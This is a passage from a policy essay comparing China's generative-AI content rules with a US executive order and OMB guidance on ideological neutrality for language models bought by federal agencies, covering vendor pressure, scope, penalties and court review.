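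Swapping the two sides' names helps show how the order differs from the guidance. OMB's two principles would read the same to a conservative and a progressive, because they name neither side's ideas. The order's opening would not, because it treats one side's ideas as ideology but not the other's. A defender could reply that a rule may mention the abuse that prompted it. That is a fair point, but an official who has to judge a doubtful answer will know which complaints the president cares about.

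Suppose a federal employee asks whether employers discriminate by race, and a model accurately summarises experiments that found they do. Officials might disagree about whether the answer is truth-seeking or DEI. Correcting climate denial carries a similar risk. It fits the instruction to prioritise scientific inquiry, but the administration has described some spending on climate programmes as woke. The vendor can cite the guidance in its defence, but the agency makes the first decision.

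The pressure may also reach people who never use a government system. Ball and Hackemann argue that companies seeking access to China may apply its strict rules to all their users, because making regional versions is expensive. An American company that wants federal contracts has a similar reason to sell everyone the version that officials like. Roytburg reports that accusations of bias have become a serious business risk, and that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had changed its model to be fairer or to please the administration, and the same change could do both.

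### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules forbid | Subversion, harm to the national image and threats to unity, along with terrorism, discrimination and other harms | Untruthful answers and hidden, intentional partisan judgments; the order singles out DEI |
| Whom they bind | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Vendors that sell language models to federal agencies |
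| Possible penalty | Suspension of the service, or prosecution if the conduct is a crime | Loss of the contract |
| What courts can review | Courts can't strike down the rules for violating free speech | Courts can enforce constitutional limits on censorship and compelled speech |
| Other models | The state blocks ChatGPT and can block other foreign services | People can choose other models, including Chinese ones |

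The main difference in content is that China's rules protect the state from criticism, and the American principles, as OMB wrote them, do not. A model that described the Tiananmen killings accurately would satisfy the American principles but could break the Chinese rules. Both governments say they want accuracy, but China also lists subjects on which an accurate answer can be illegal. The American order's treatment of DEI is also one-sided in content, and would be even if the order applied to only one government office.

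The other rows of the table concern power. China's rules cover nearly everything the public can use, but exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public. The American rules let a company sell any model to private customers. That freedom matters less to a company that depends on federal contracts, but people who distrust a model approved for government use can still use another. The Chinese government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, months before its chatbot rules took effect.

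Courts limit the government more in the United States than in China, though not equally in every case. Ball and Hackemann think the Constitution would probably stop the government from censoring AI companies or forcing them to express its views. It is less clear how far this protects a company that sells to the government, which has more freedom in choosing what to buy than in deciding what others may say. And if a company quietly retrains its model to please a customer, there may be no official decision to challenge. China's courts are under the Communist Party's leadership, and the Measures send complaints to the same departments that enforce the rules.

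The content of a government's standard can change separately from the power it gives that government. If China applied its list only to models that its ministries buy, those models would still withhold information about a documented massacre, but citizens could ask another model about it. If Congress extended the two American principles to every model on sale, their wording would be no more partisan than it is now. But federal officials would decide what counts as truthful for everyone, and one partisan ruling could change the answers of every model in the country.
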